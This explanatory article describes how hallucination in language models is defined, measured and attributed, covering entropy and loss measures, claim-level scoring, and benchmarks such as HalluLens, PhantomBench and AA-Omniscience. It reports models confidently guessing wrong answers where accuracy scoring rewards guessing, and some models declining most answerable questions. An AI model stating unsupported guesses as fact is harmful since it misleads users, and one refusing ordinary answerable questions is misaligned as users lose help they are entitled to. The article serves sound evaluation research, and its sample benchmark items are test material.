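# How hallucination in language models is measured and traced to its causes

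## What counts as a hallucination, and the quantities used to measure it

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the source the user supplied. Examples include invented legal precedents, wrong birthdays, and summaries that reverse the meaning of an article. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer.

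Some measures of hallucination are simple counts of wrong answers. Others come from information theory, the mathematics of probability and surprise, and understanding them requires knowing what a language model computes.

### Probabilities and loss

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability that a model $q$ gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

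$$q(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Truth does not appear anywhere in this formula. A false sentence can be more probable than a true one.

In the main stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the next token is "Canberra". A model that gives "Canberra" probability 0.8 has a loss of $-\log_2 0.8 = 0.32$ bits, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit to the loss, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. (Most software uses natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.) This example only illustrates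 the arithmetic, since real models seldom get this question wrong because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, country capitals appear repeatedly in training text.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, the entropy of its prediction is 0.88 bits. If the probabilities for Canberra and Sydney are swapped, the entropy stays the same, although the wrong city is now the most probable answer. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, not on which answer is true, and this limits every detection method that relies on it.

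Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. It is the average negative log-probability that $q$ gives to samples drawn from $p$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$$

When $p$ puts all its weight on one token, the sum reduces to $-\log_2 q(\text{correct token})$, which is the loss in the Canberra example. Swapping the two cities' probabilities raises that loss from 0.32 to 2.74 bits but does not change the entropy.

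Test loss is the cross-entropy of a model on real text that its developers held out of training. Over $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 q(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Perplexity expresses the loss $L$ on another scale, as $2^L$ when $L$ is in bits. If a model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to the two tokens of a test text, the test loss is 1.82 bits per token and the perplexity is 3.54. The model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how many tokens the text is split into, so it is a poor way to compare models that divide text differently. Loss per token has the same weakness.

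The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the number of extra bits that one pays for using $q$ in place of $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

Training cannot change $H(p)$, the entropy of the text, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers this divergence by the same amount. The order of the two distributions can change the divergence greatly. Suppose the true text always continues with "Canberra", and a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. Then $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.32 bits, but $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite, because the model sometimes produces a token that has zero probability under the true distribution.

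### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be so. Among all the answers to which it gives probability $t$, a fraction $t$ should be correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{probability} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster: on the days with a 30% forecast, it should rain about 30% of the time. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into bins by their probability and averages the gap between accuracy and probability in each bin, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ it holds:

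$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean probability}_b\bigr|$$

If a model gives 0.8 to each of a hundred answers and sixty are right, the gap in that bin is 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition at a single cutoff. They take all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and measure the difference, $\delta$, between how often such texts occur in the model's own output and how often they occur in real text. This difference should be small after ordinary training. To see why, suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the texts above the cutoff by one common factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor, measured where the factor equals 1, has size exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change to the factor lowers the loss, and training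 should already have made that change.

A calibrated model can still give false answers, since a fifth of the answers to which it assigns probability 0.8 are wrong. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, but the forecast is useless for telling wet days from dry ones. Calibration can also get worse in later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and please its users. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The charts show good calibration after the first stage of training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal adjusts the model's behaviour.

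### Rival definitions

All of these quantities are exact, but the concept of hallucination is less so, because different fields have used the word for different failures. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in language research to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. They also separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes. For example, if an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast, a summary saying the company beat the forecast contains an intrinsic hallucination.

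Chatbots often answer without a source text, and the meaning of "hallucination" shifted to false statements about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it broadly as "plausible yet nonfactual content". By this definition, a model hallucinates if it says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to that shift in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, meaning its training data or the user's input, and treat factual accuracy as a separate matter. Under this definition, a false answer that agrees with the training data is not a hallucination, but a true answer that departs from the user's document is. Their reason is partly practical, since facts change and people dispute them,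 whereas the training data stay fixed once training ends. The two problems also have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it documents to consult adds knowledge.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Whether a false answer matches the training data also makes no difference to someone who acts on it.

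Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination more strictly, as a confident wrong answer, which excludes "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe". Only 35% of the papers they audited define it that way. They argue that hedging gives readers a reason to check an answer, which a flat assertion doesn't. A response is confident in this sense if its wording does not explicitly express uncertainty, even if the answer has a low probability in the formulas above. For example, a model can give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, draw it by chance and state it without hedging.

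These definitions can classify the same answer differently. Suppose that in 2026 a user pastes in a newspaper article from 2022 and asks which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The article names Tokyo, the model's training text ends in 2023, and the model answers "Tokyo."

| Definition | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the source | Not a hallucination: the article names Tokyo | An article from 2025 |
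| False about the world | Hallucination: Paris hosted the Games in 2024 | The same question in 2022 |
| Inconsistent with training data or input | Not a hallucination: both agree with the answer | No article, and training text that reports the Paris Games |
| Confidently wrong | Hallucination: the answer is false and carries no hedge | "Possibly Tokyo, but I am not sure" |

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its definition. Two teams using different definitions could grade the same thousand answers correctly and report very different rates.

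Liu and colleagues think a single scheme can cover all of this. Every test, they argue, depends on three choices: a reference world that fixes what is true, the view of that world available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In their opening example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination, and a researcher who studies general question answering might not, because they assume different reference worlds. Under the scheme, each has to state which one they are using.

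That makes the term clearer, but the definition fits older usage less closely than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues would label claims that nobody can evaluate "unknown" and not count them as hallucinations, whereas research on summarisation does count unsupported additions. The definition matches that research only if one adds a rule that anything absent from the source is false. A drawback of the "at least one claim" condition is that it gives a long biography with one wrong date the same label as a biography that is wrong throughout.

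### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation", a clinical word for false stories that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The term now has two conflicting technical meanings.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The paper explicitly excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data.

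Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for persistent errors, the confident wrong answers that no tested rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If any of those changes produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The Sotorasib error, which Farquhar and colleagues consider a clear confabulation, is a semantic illusion by this definition. The two senses of "confabulation" overlap. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Those answers are arbitrary, and if no rewording ever produced the right date, they would be persistent as well. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both the 2024 and the 2026 paper, so readers can't tell which meaning applies from the research group. "Arbitrary error" and "persistent error" are safer terms.

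### Measuring, detecting and attributing

Measuring how much a model hallucinates yields a rate: the share of some stated set of outputs that are hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues write the error rate of a model $q$ as the probability that a text drawn from it lands in the set $E$ of errors:

$$\text{err} = \Pr_{x \sim q}[x \in E]$$

The hallucination rate depends on both the model and the questions. The same model can have a rate near zero when asked about capital cities and a high rate when asked for the birthdays of obscure people.

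Detecting a single hallucination is different from measuring how often a model hallucinates. A detector scores one response by how likely it is to be false, usually when the correct answer isn't available. Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. High entropy is a warning sign. This method can flag arbitrary errors without an answer key, but it doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. The share of answers a detector flags also can't be read directly as a hallucination rate, because a detector can miss false answers and flag true ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and a detector flags 80 of the false answers and 90 of the true ones. The hallucination rate is 10%, but the detector has flagged 17% of the answers, and fewer than half of those flagged are false.

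Attribution means assigning an error to a cause, and it usually requires comparing models or conditions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so its error rate on that question was 100%, and a detector might have flagged the variation between its answers. Neither the error rate nor the variation explains the mistake. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to the model processing text as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and arrives at one. The comparison suggests that the error comes from the model rather than from missing facts, provided that the two systems learned from similar data, which they assume but do not show.

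## Counting false answers: how a hallucination rate is computed

To compute a hallucination rate, a tester chooses a set of prompts, collects a model's answers, grades each one as right, wrong or abstained, and divides the number of wrong answers by some total. The rate depends on the testing conditions as well as the questions. A model usually makes fewer errors when it can search the web than when it works from memory, and it tends to abstain more if told to answer only when confident. Programs usually draw a model's tokens at random, so some testers collect several answers to each question and average the results. The grader is often another language model, which compares each answer with a reference answer and makes some mistakes.

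The total used as the denominator can change which model looks better. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Model B answers all 100, getting 45 right and 55 wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 40% | 45% |
| Errors per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 55% |
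| Errors per attempted answer | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 43% | 55% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 50% | 100% |
| Right minus wrong | right − wrong | +10 | −10 |

Model B scores better only on accuracy, which treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. A user can use errors per question to estimate how many false answers to expect from the whole set, and errors per attempted answer to judge how far to trust an answer the model gives. Errors per question not answered correctly excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

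Real models can score almost the same on one of these measures and very differently on another. For PreciseWikiQA, a test in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. They report the share of attempted answers that were false. Two models from 2024 were close on this measure, with 48% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the Llama model declined to answer 83% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%. The Llama model therefore gave false answers to about 8% of all the questions, and GPT-4o to about 43%. GPT-4o also answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for the Llama model.

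Errors per question not answered correctly can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Model A learns the answers to ten of the questions on which it abstained, and nothing else changes. It now has 50 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. The rate rises from 50% to 60% because the number of errors stays at 30 while the denominator shrinks from 60 to 50.

### Splitting long answers into claims

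For long answers, some testers grade each claim separately instead of giving the whole text one label. In FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, a language model breaks the text into short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker then compares each statement with a reference source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

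A model might write, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910." Only the last date is wrong; it should be 1911. The sentence can be split into four claims: her place of birth, her year of birth and the two dated prizes. One of the four is false, so the error rate is 25%. Separating each prize from its year gives six claims and a rate of 17%. A tester who counts whole answers would report 100%.

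The share of supported claims favours short answers, since a model can score 100% by making one safe statement. Later methods therefore also reward coverage. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, in which a language model checks each claim with Google searches, along with a score that combines two quantities. If an answer contains $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, and a reader would want about $K$ facts, then

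$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is the precision and $R_K$ is the recall. With $K = 32$, an answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim has a precision of 90% and a recall of 28%, for a combined score of 0.43. An answer with 30 supported and ten unsupported claims scores 0.83, nearly twice as high, although it has ten times as many unsupported claims.

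LongWiki, a long-answer task in HalluLens, reports these quantities with $K = 32$. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Qwen2.5-14B (65% to 53%), but Qwen2.5-14B had higher recall and a slightly higher combined score (60 to 59). GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models, yet 29% of the claims in its answers lacked support. Some of those claims may have been true, because a correct statement also counts against the model if the reference source omits it.

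### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about invented subjects are simpler to grade because there is no right answer to look up. The grader only has to decide whether the model declined, and any other response is an error. For example, one HalluLens task asks about an invented animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a printer from an invented brand. The share of such questions that models answered as if the subject were real ranged from 7% for Llama-3.1-405B to 86% for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o at 42%.

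The tester has to make sure that the invented subjects don't actually exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated names automatically and searched for them in Dolma, an open collection of training text with more than 2.6 trillion tokens. To make a technical term, their program joined pieces of real words. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to produce "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event or a conference, it attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human". The program discarded any name that appeared even once in Dolma under any of four capitalisation patterns, which left 62,411 concepts.

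Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of responses that do not abstain. Across six small open models, the rate was 16% when the question asked whether the concept existed and 33% when it asked what the concept meant. The second wording assumes that the concept exists, and many of the models answered as if it did. The rate varied more between models, from 7% for Llama-3.1-8B to 73% for Gemma 3-12B.

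Something absent from Dolma may still exist. A reader can also work out what some of the generated names mean. For example, a model that explains "Dock Hill miners' strike" as a strike by miners at Dock Hill has invented very little, but a grader could still count the response as a hallucination. Two human raters found the invented names of events and other entities less specific than the names of rare real ones, which suggests that the problem extends beyond a few odd cases.

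A model can also get a low hallucination rate on invented subjects by declining too often in general. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of the six models in PhantomBench, but it also declined 83% of the answerable questions in PreciseWikiQA. Jung and Gonen also found that models that often abstain on invented concepts tend to abstain more on real ones. A hallucination rate on invented subjects should therefore be reported with a refusal rate on real subjects, as in HalluLens.

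### AA-Omniscience and its late-2026 results

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. The models answer without web search or documents, and are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

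A grading model sorts the answers into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response saying that the tested model is unsure of the value counts as not attempted. The last group is only for responses that give no answer, so a hedged wrong guess should count as incorrect. It would not count as a hallucination under the stricter definition, which requires a confident wrong answer.

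With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unattempted questions, the two main formulas are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those answered partially. The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers, so a model that declined every question would score 0. That would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025, when only three had positive scores, the highest being 4.8.

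Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). The difference between the two figures means that the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 57%, give or take a few points for rounding.

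Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a rate of 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A rate of 4% means that a model gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions, whatever its accuracy, so these Gemini models made far fewer errors than Fable 5.2, but they also gave fewer correct answers. A very small model can plausibly rank this high because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge how sure it is.

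In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on its earlier set of questions had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. This is a real improvement, because higher accuracy shrinks the denominator, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44% for the rate to drop this far. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones. Most models' net scores dropped as a result, though the models had not changed, so scores from September and November are not on the same scale.

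Memorised test questions could also distort the results. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones. But the questions are deliberately hard, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that models would fall into the same groups on easier or harder questions.

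### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many prominent tests report accuracy alone, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason hallucination persists. Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

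Now suppose that each wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention still earns zero. The expected score of a guess is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is positive only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold $t$ is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points put the threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by awarding $t$ points for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

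Under this rule Model A scores $40 - 30L$ and Model B scores $45 - 55L$. They tie at $L = 0.2$, and Model A leads at any larger penalty. Once $L$ exceeds 4/3, a model that never answers beats both. No single value of $L$ suits every use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. The model can then adjust how readily it answers, as students do when they know whether an exam deducts marks.

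"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests from four public leaderboards in mid-2025. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its graders score responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale, where a "fair" response that contains factual errors or hallucinations earns 5 or 6. "I don't know" may well earn only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, so a model could still score higher by making something up.

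The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. Kalai and colleagues do not accept calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

Scoring has shifted slightly since that survey. The overall ranking that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience and 10% to accuracy on the same test.

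### Stated and unstated scoring rules

Reluctance to guess can lower a model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the bare questions, the older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly but also only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer most of the questions. They then added a rule to each question that gave no credit for abstaining, and GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same rule, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so GPT-5-mini had been declining mostly where it did not know the answer.

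The main experiment tested whether different scoring rules would favour a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 stated in the question. They also scored answers to the questions with no penalty stated. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

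| Model | Unstated rule, $L=0$ | Unstated rule, $L=1$ | Stated rule, $L=0$ | Stated rule, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

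With an unstated rule and no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy. The method lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who chose between methods by accuracy would reject it. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers, which is the score at $L=0$ minus the score at $L=1$. That share falls from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

With stated rules, the method helped every model at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues take this as support for open rubrics, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. At $L=1$ the method also helps when the model isn't told about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. At $L=0$ abstaining makes no sense, so the gain under a stated rule comes from a different method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

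Stating the rule raised every model's score at $L=1$ even without the method, with the largest gain for Grok 4, from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by declining every question. Scores that low mean the models answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

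Kalai and colleagues did not train any models. They used finished ones and changed only the instructions, the method and the scoring, so the experiment shows which methods a scoreboard would reward. It cannot show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers pursuing accuracy. It also does not test whether training on stated penalties would make a model more careful in ordinary conversation, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify how sure they want it to be. Wrong answers fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose, so developers can sometimes improve both, but the published scores do not show what OpenAI changed to achieve this.

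## Why a low test loss does not mean few hallucinations

Test loss measures how well a model predicts held-out text that people wrote. It usually falls smoothly as models get bigger, and computing it does not require reference answers or a grader, as counting false answers does. But hallucinations occur in text the model writes, so a lower test loss does not necessarily mean fewer hallucinations.

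Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference between predicting text well and generating true statements with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model predicts text better if it assigns a realistic probability to sentences like this. For example, a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if the same model generates such a sentence with a made-up name, restaurant and day, it will almost certainly be false.

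### Forward and reverse cross-entropy

Let $p$ be the true distribution of documents and $q$ the model's distribution. Test loss estimates $H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$, the forward cross-entropy, from documents drawn from $p$. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two distributions:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here the documents come from the model, and the logarithm measures how improbable they are under the true distribution.

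We assume for now that $p$ produces only true documents. A false document then has $p(x) = 0$ and adds nothing to the first sum, however probable the model makes it. Falsehoods affect the test loss only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one and any probability the model gives to false documents is unavailable for true ones. The second sum, by contrast, is infinite if the model can produce even one false document.

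Suppose a model draws from the true distribution half the time and writes a falsehood the other half. Every true document now has half its proper probability, $q(x) = p(x)/2$, so

$$-\log_2 q(x) = -\log_2 p(x) + 1$$

The model's test loss is exactly one bit per document higher than a perfect model's. For a 500-token document, that is 0.002 bits per token, which raises the perplexity by about 0.14%. Yet half of the model's output is false, and its reverse cross-entropy is infinite.

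Kalai and Vempala describe the opposite case in an appendix. They start with any model and make it output only the word "yay" 99% of the time and its usual text the other 1%. The new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Each real document keeps at least a hundredth of its former probability, so the loss rises by at most $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits per document.

The table compares several such mixtures with a perfect model, assuming that "yay" is never a real document.

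| Model's output | Extra loss per document | Extra loss per token (500 tokens) | Share of false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% true text, 10% falsehoods | 0.15 bits | 0.0003 bits | 10% |
| 50% true text, 50% falsehoods | 1 bit | 0.002 bits | 50% |
| 1% true text, 99% falsehoods | 6.64 bits | 0.0133 bits | 99% |
| 1% true text, 99% "yay" | 6.64 bits | 0.0133 bits | 0% |

The last two models have the same test loss, although one writes almost only falsehoods and the other writes none. This is one reason Kalai and Vempala based their theory of hallucination on calibration instead of loss.

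A low enough loss does rule out frequent falsehoods. Let $D$ be the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ in bits per document. If $p$ produces only truths, then

$$\text{err} \le 1 - 2^{-D}$$

The bound holds because, for a given share of falsehoods, $D$ is smallest when the probabilities of all the truths are scaled down by the same factor, as in the table's mixtures. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, $D$ would have to be under 0.15 bits for a whole document. Nobody can check this for ordinary text, because the measured loss is $D$ plus the entropy of the text, which nobody knows that precisely. Kalai and Vempala add that a model cannot be expected to reach a KL divergence near zero, whereas good calibration is achievable.

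The bound is more useful for short factual answers. After "The capital of Australia is", accurate text has essentially one continuation, so its entropy is close to zero. A model with a loss of 0.015 bits on the next token gives "Canberra" a probability of 99%, which leaves 1% for all the wrong answers. Test loss on the answers to factual questions therefore indicates how likely errors are, but averaging it over a long document hides most of that information. If the probability of one factual token out of 500 drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the average loss rises by only 0.0017 bits per token.

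### How training spreads probability

Forward cross-entropy is infinite if a model gives zero probability to even one real document. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting behaviour "mass-covering". To keep some probability on everything in the training data, a model fills in the gaps between training texts and so gives probability to sequences it has never seen. It could not write anything new otherwise, but some of these sequences are false, and the loss does little to separate them from the true ones.

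Even a small amount of misplaced probability adds up over a long text. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, imagine a model that gives a total probability of 0.001 to unsuitable tokens at each step. The chance that a text of 200 tokens contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

and one such token can make the rest of the text incoherent. Removing all of them would lower the test loss by only about 0.0014 bits per token.

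Programs that generate text often adjust the model's probabilities before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. These adjustments often improve the text, but they can make the test loss infinite, because the test text sometimes contains a token whose probability has been set to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) attributes this conflict to the difference between scoring and generating text. A model needs to give poor text some probability in order to rank it, but might write better if it gave poor text none.

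### Estimating the reverse cross-entropy

Reverse cross-entropy would catch the falsehoods that test loss misses, but nobody knows the true probability of an arbitrary sentence, so researchers have mostly used a second language model to estimate it. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (Cífka et al., 2018) trained several sentence generators on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries, then scored their output with a language model trained on a large news archive.

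Some of the generators had a lower reverse cross-entropy than real sentences, which is nominally better. Cífka and colleagues took this as a clear sign of mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of safe outputs. A model that writes only "yay" shows how this can happen. If one real document in a million consists of the word "yay", each "yay" scores about 20 bits, while an ordinary document of 500 tokens at 3 bits per token scores 1,500. The "yay" model would get a far lower reverse cross-entropy than the true distribution. Cífka and colleagues also describe the measure as one of plausibility or fluency, and their human raters judged fluency, not truth.

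Meister and colleagues used GPT-J as their reference model. It is an open model with about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest generators they tested. They applied five ways of adjusting token probabilities to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, each at many strengths. Stronger adjustments generally raised the forward cross-entropy and lowered the reverse one. In their terms, the models gained precision, meaning that more of what they could write was probable under GPT-J, but lost recall, meaning that they could write less of what people write.

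The best text came from intermediate settings. Meister and colleagues judged quality with MAUVE, a score for how closely a body of generated text resembles human writing. Across settings, the rank correlation between MAUVE and reverse cross-entropy was close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.08. Reverse KL divergence correlated much more strongly with MAUVE, between −0.73 and −0.80 (negative because lower divergence went with better text). Reverse KL divergence is the reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the model's own output, so more varied output lowers it, and a model cannot get a good score just by repeating a few safe phrases.

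A stand-in also has its own errors. If it gives a common misconception a high probability, a model that repeats the misconception gets a good score. Using real text as the reference avoids this problem but creates another, since every token that differs from the one in the text has zero probability. Meister and colleagues therefore added a millionth to each probability. The penalty for an absent token is then about 20 bits instead of infinite, whether the token is a harmless synonym or a false date. An artificial task avoids both problems if the tester knows the true distribution, for example from the dictionary behind a scrambled text.

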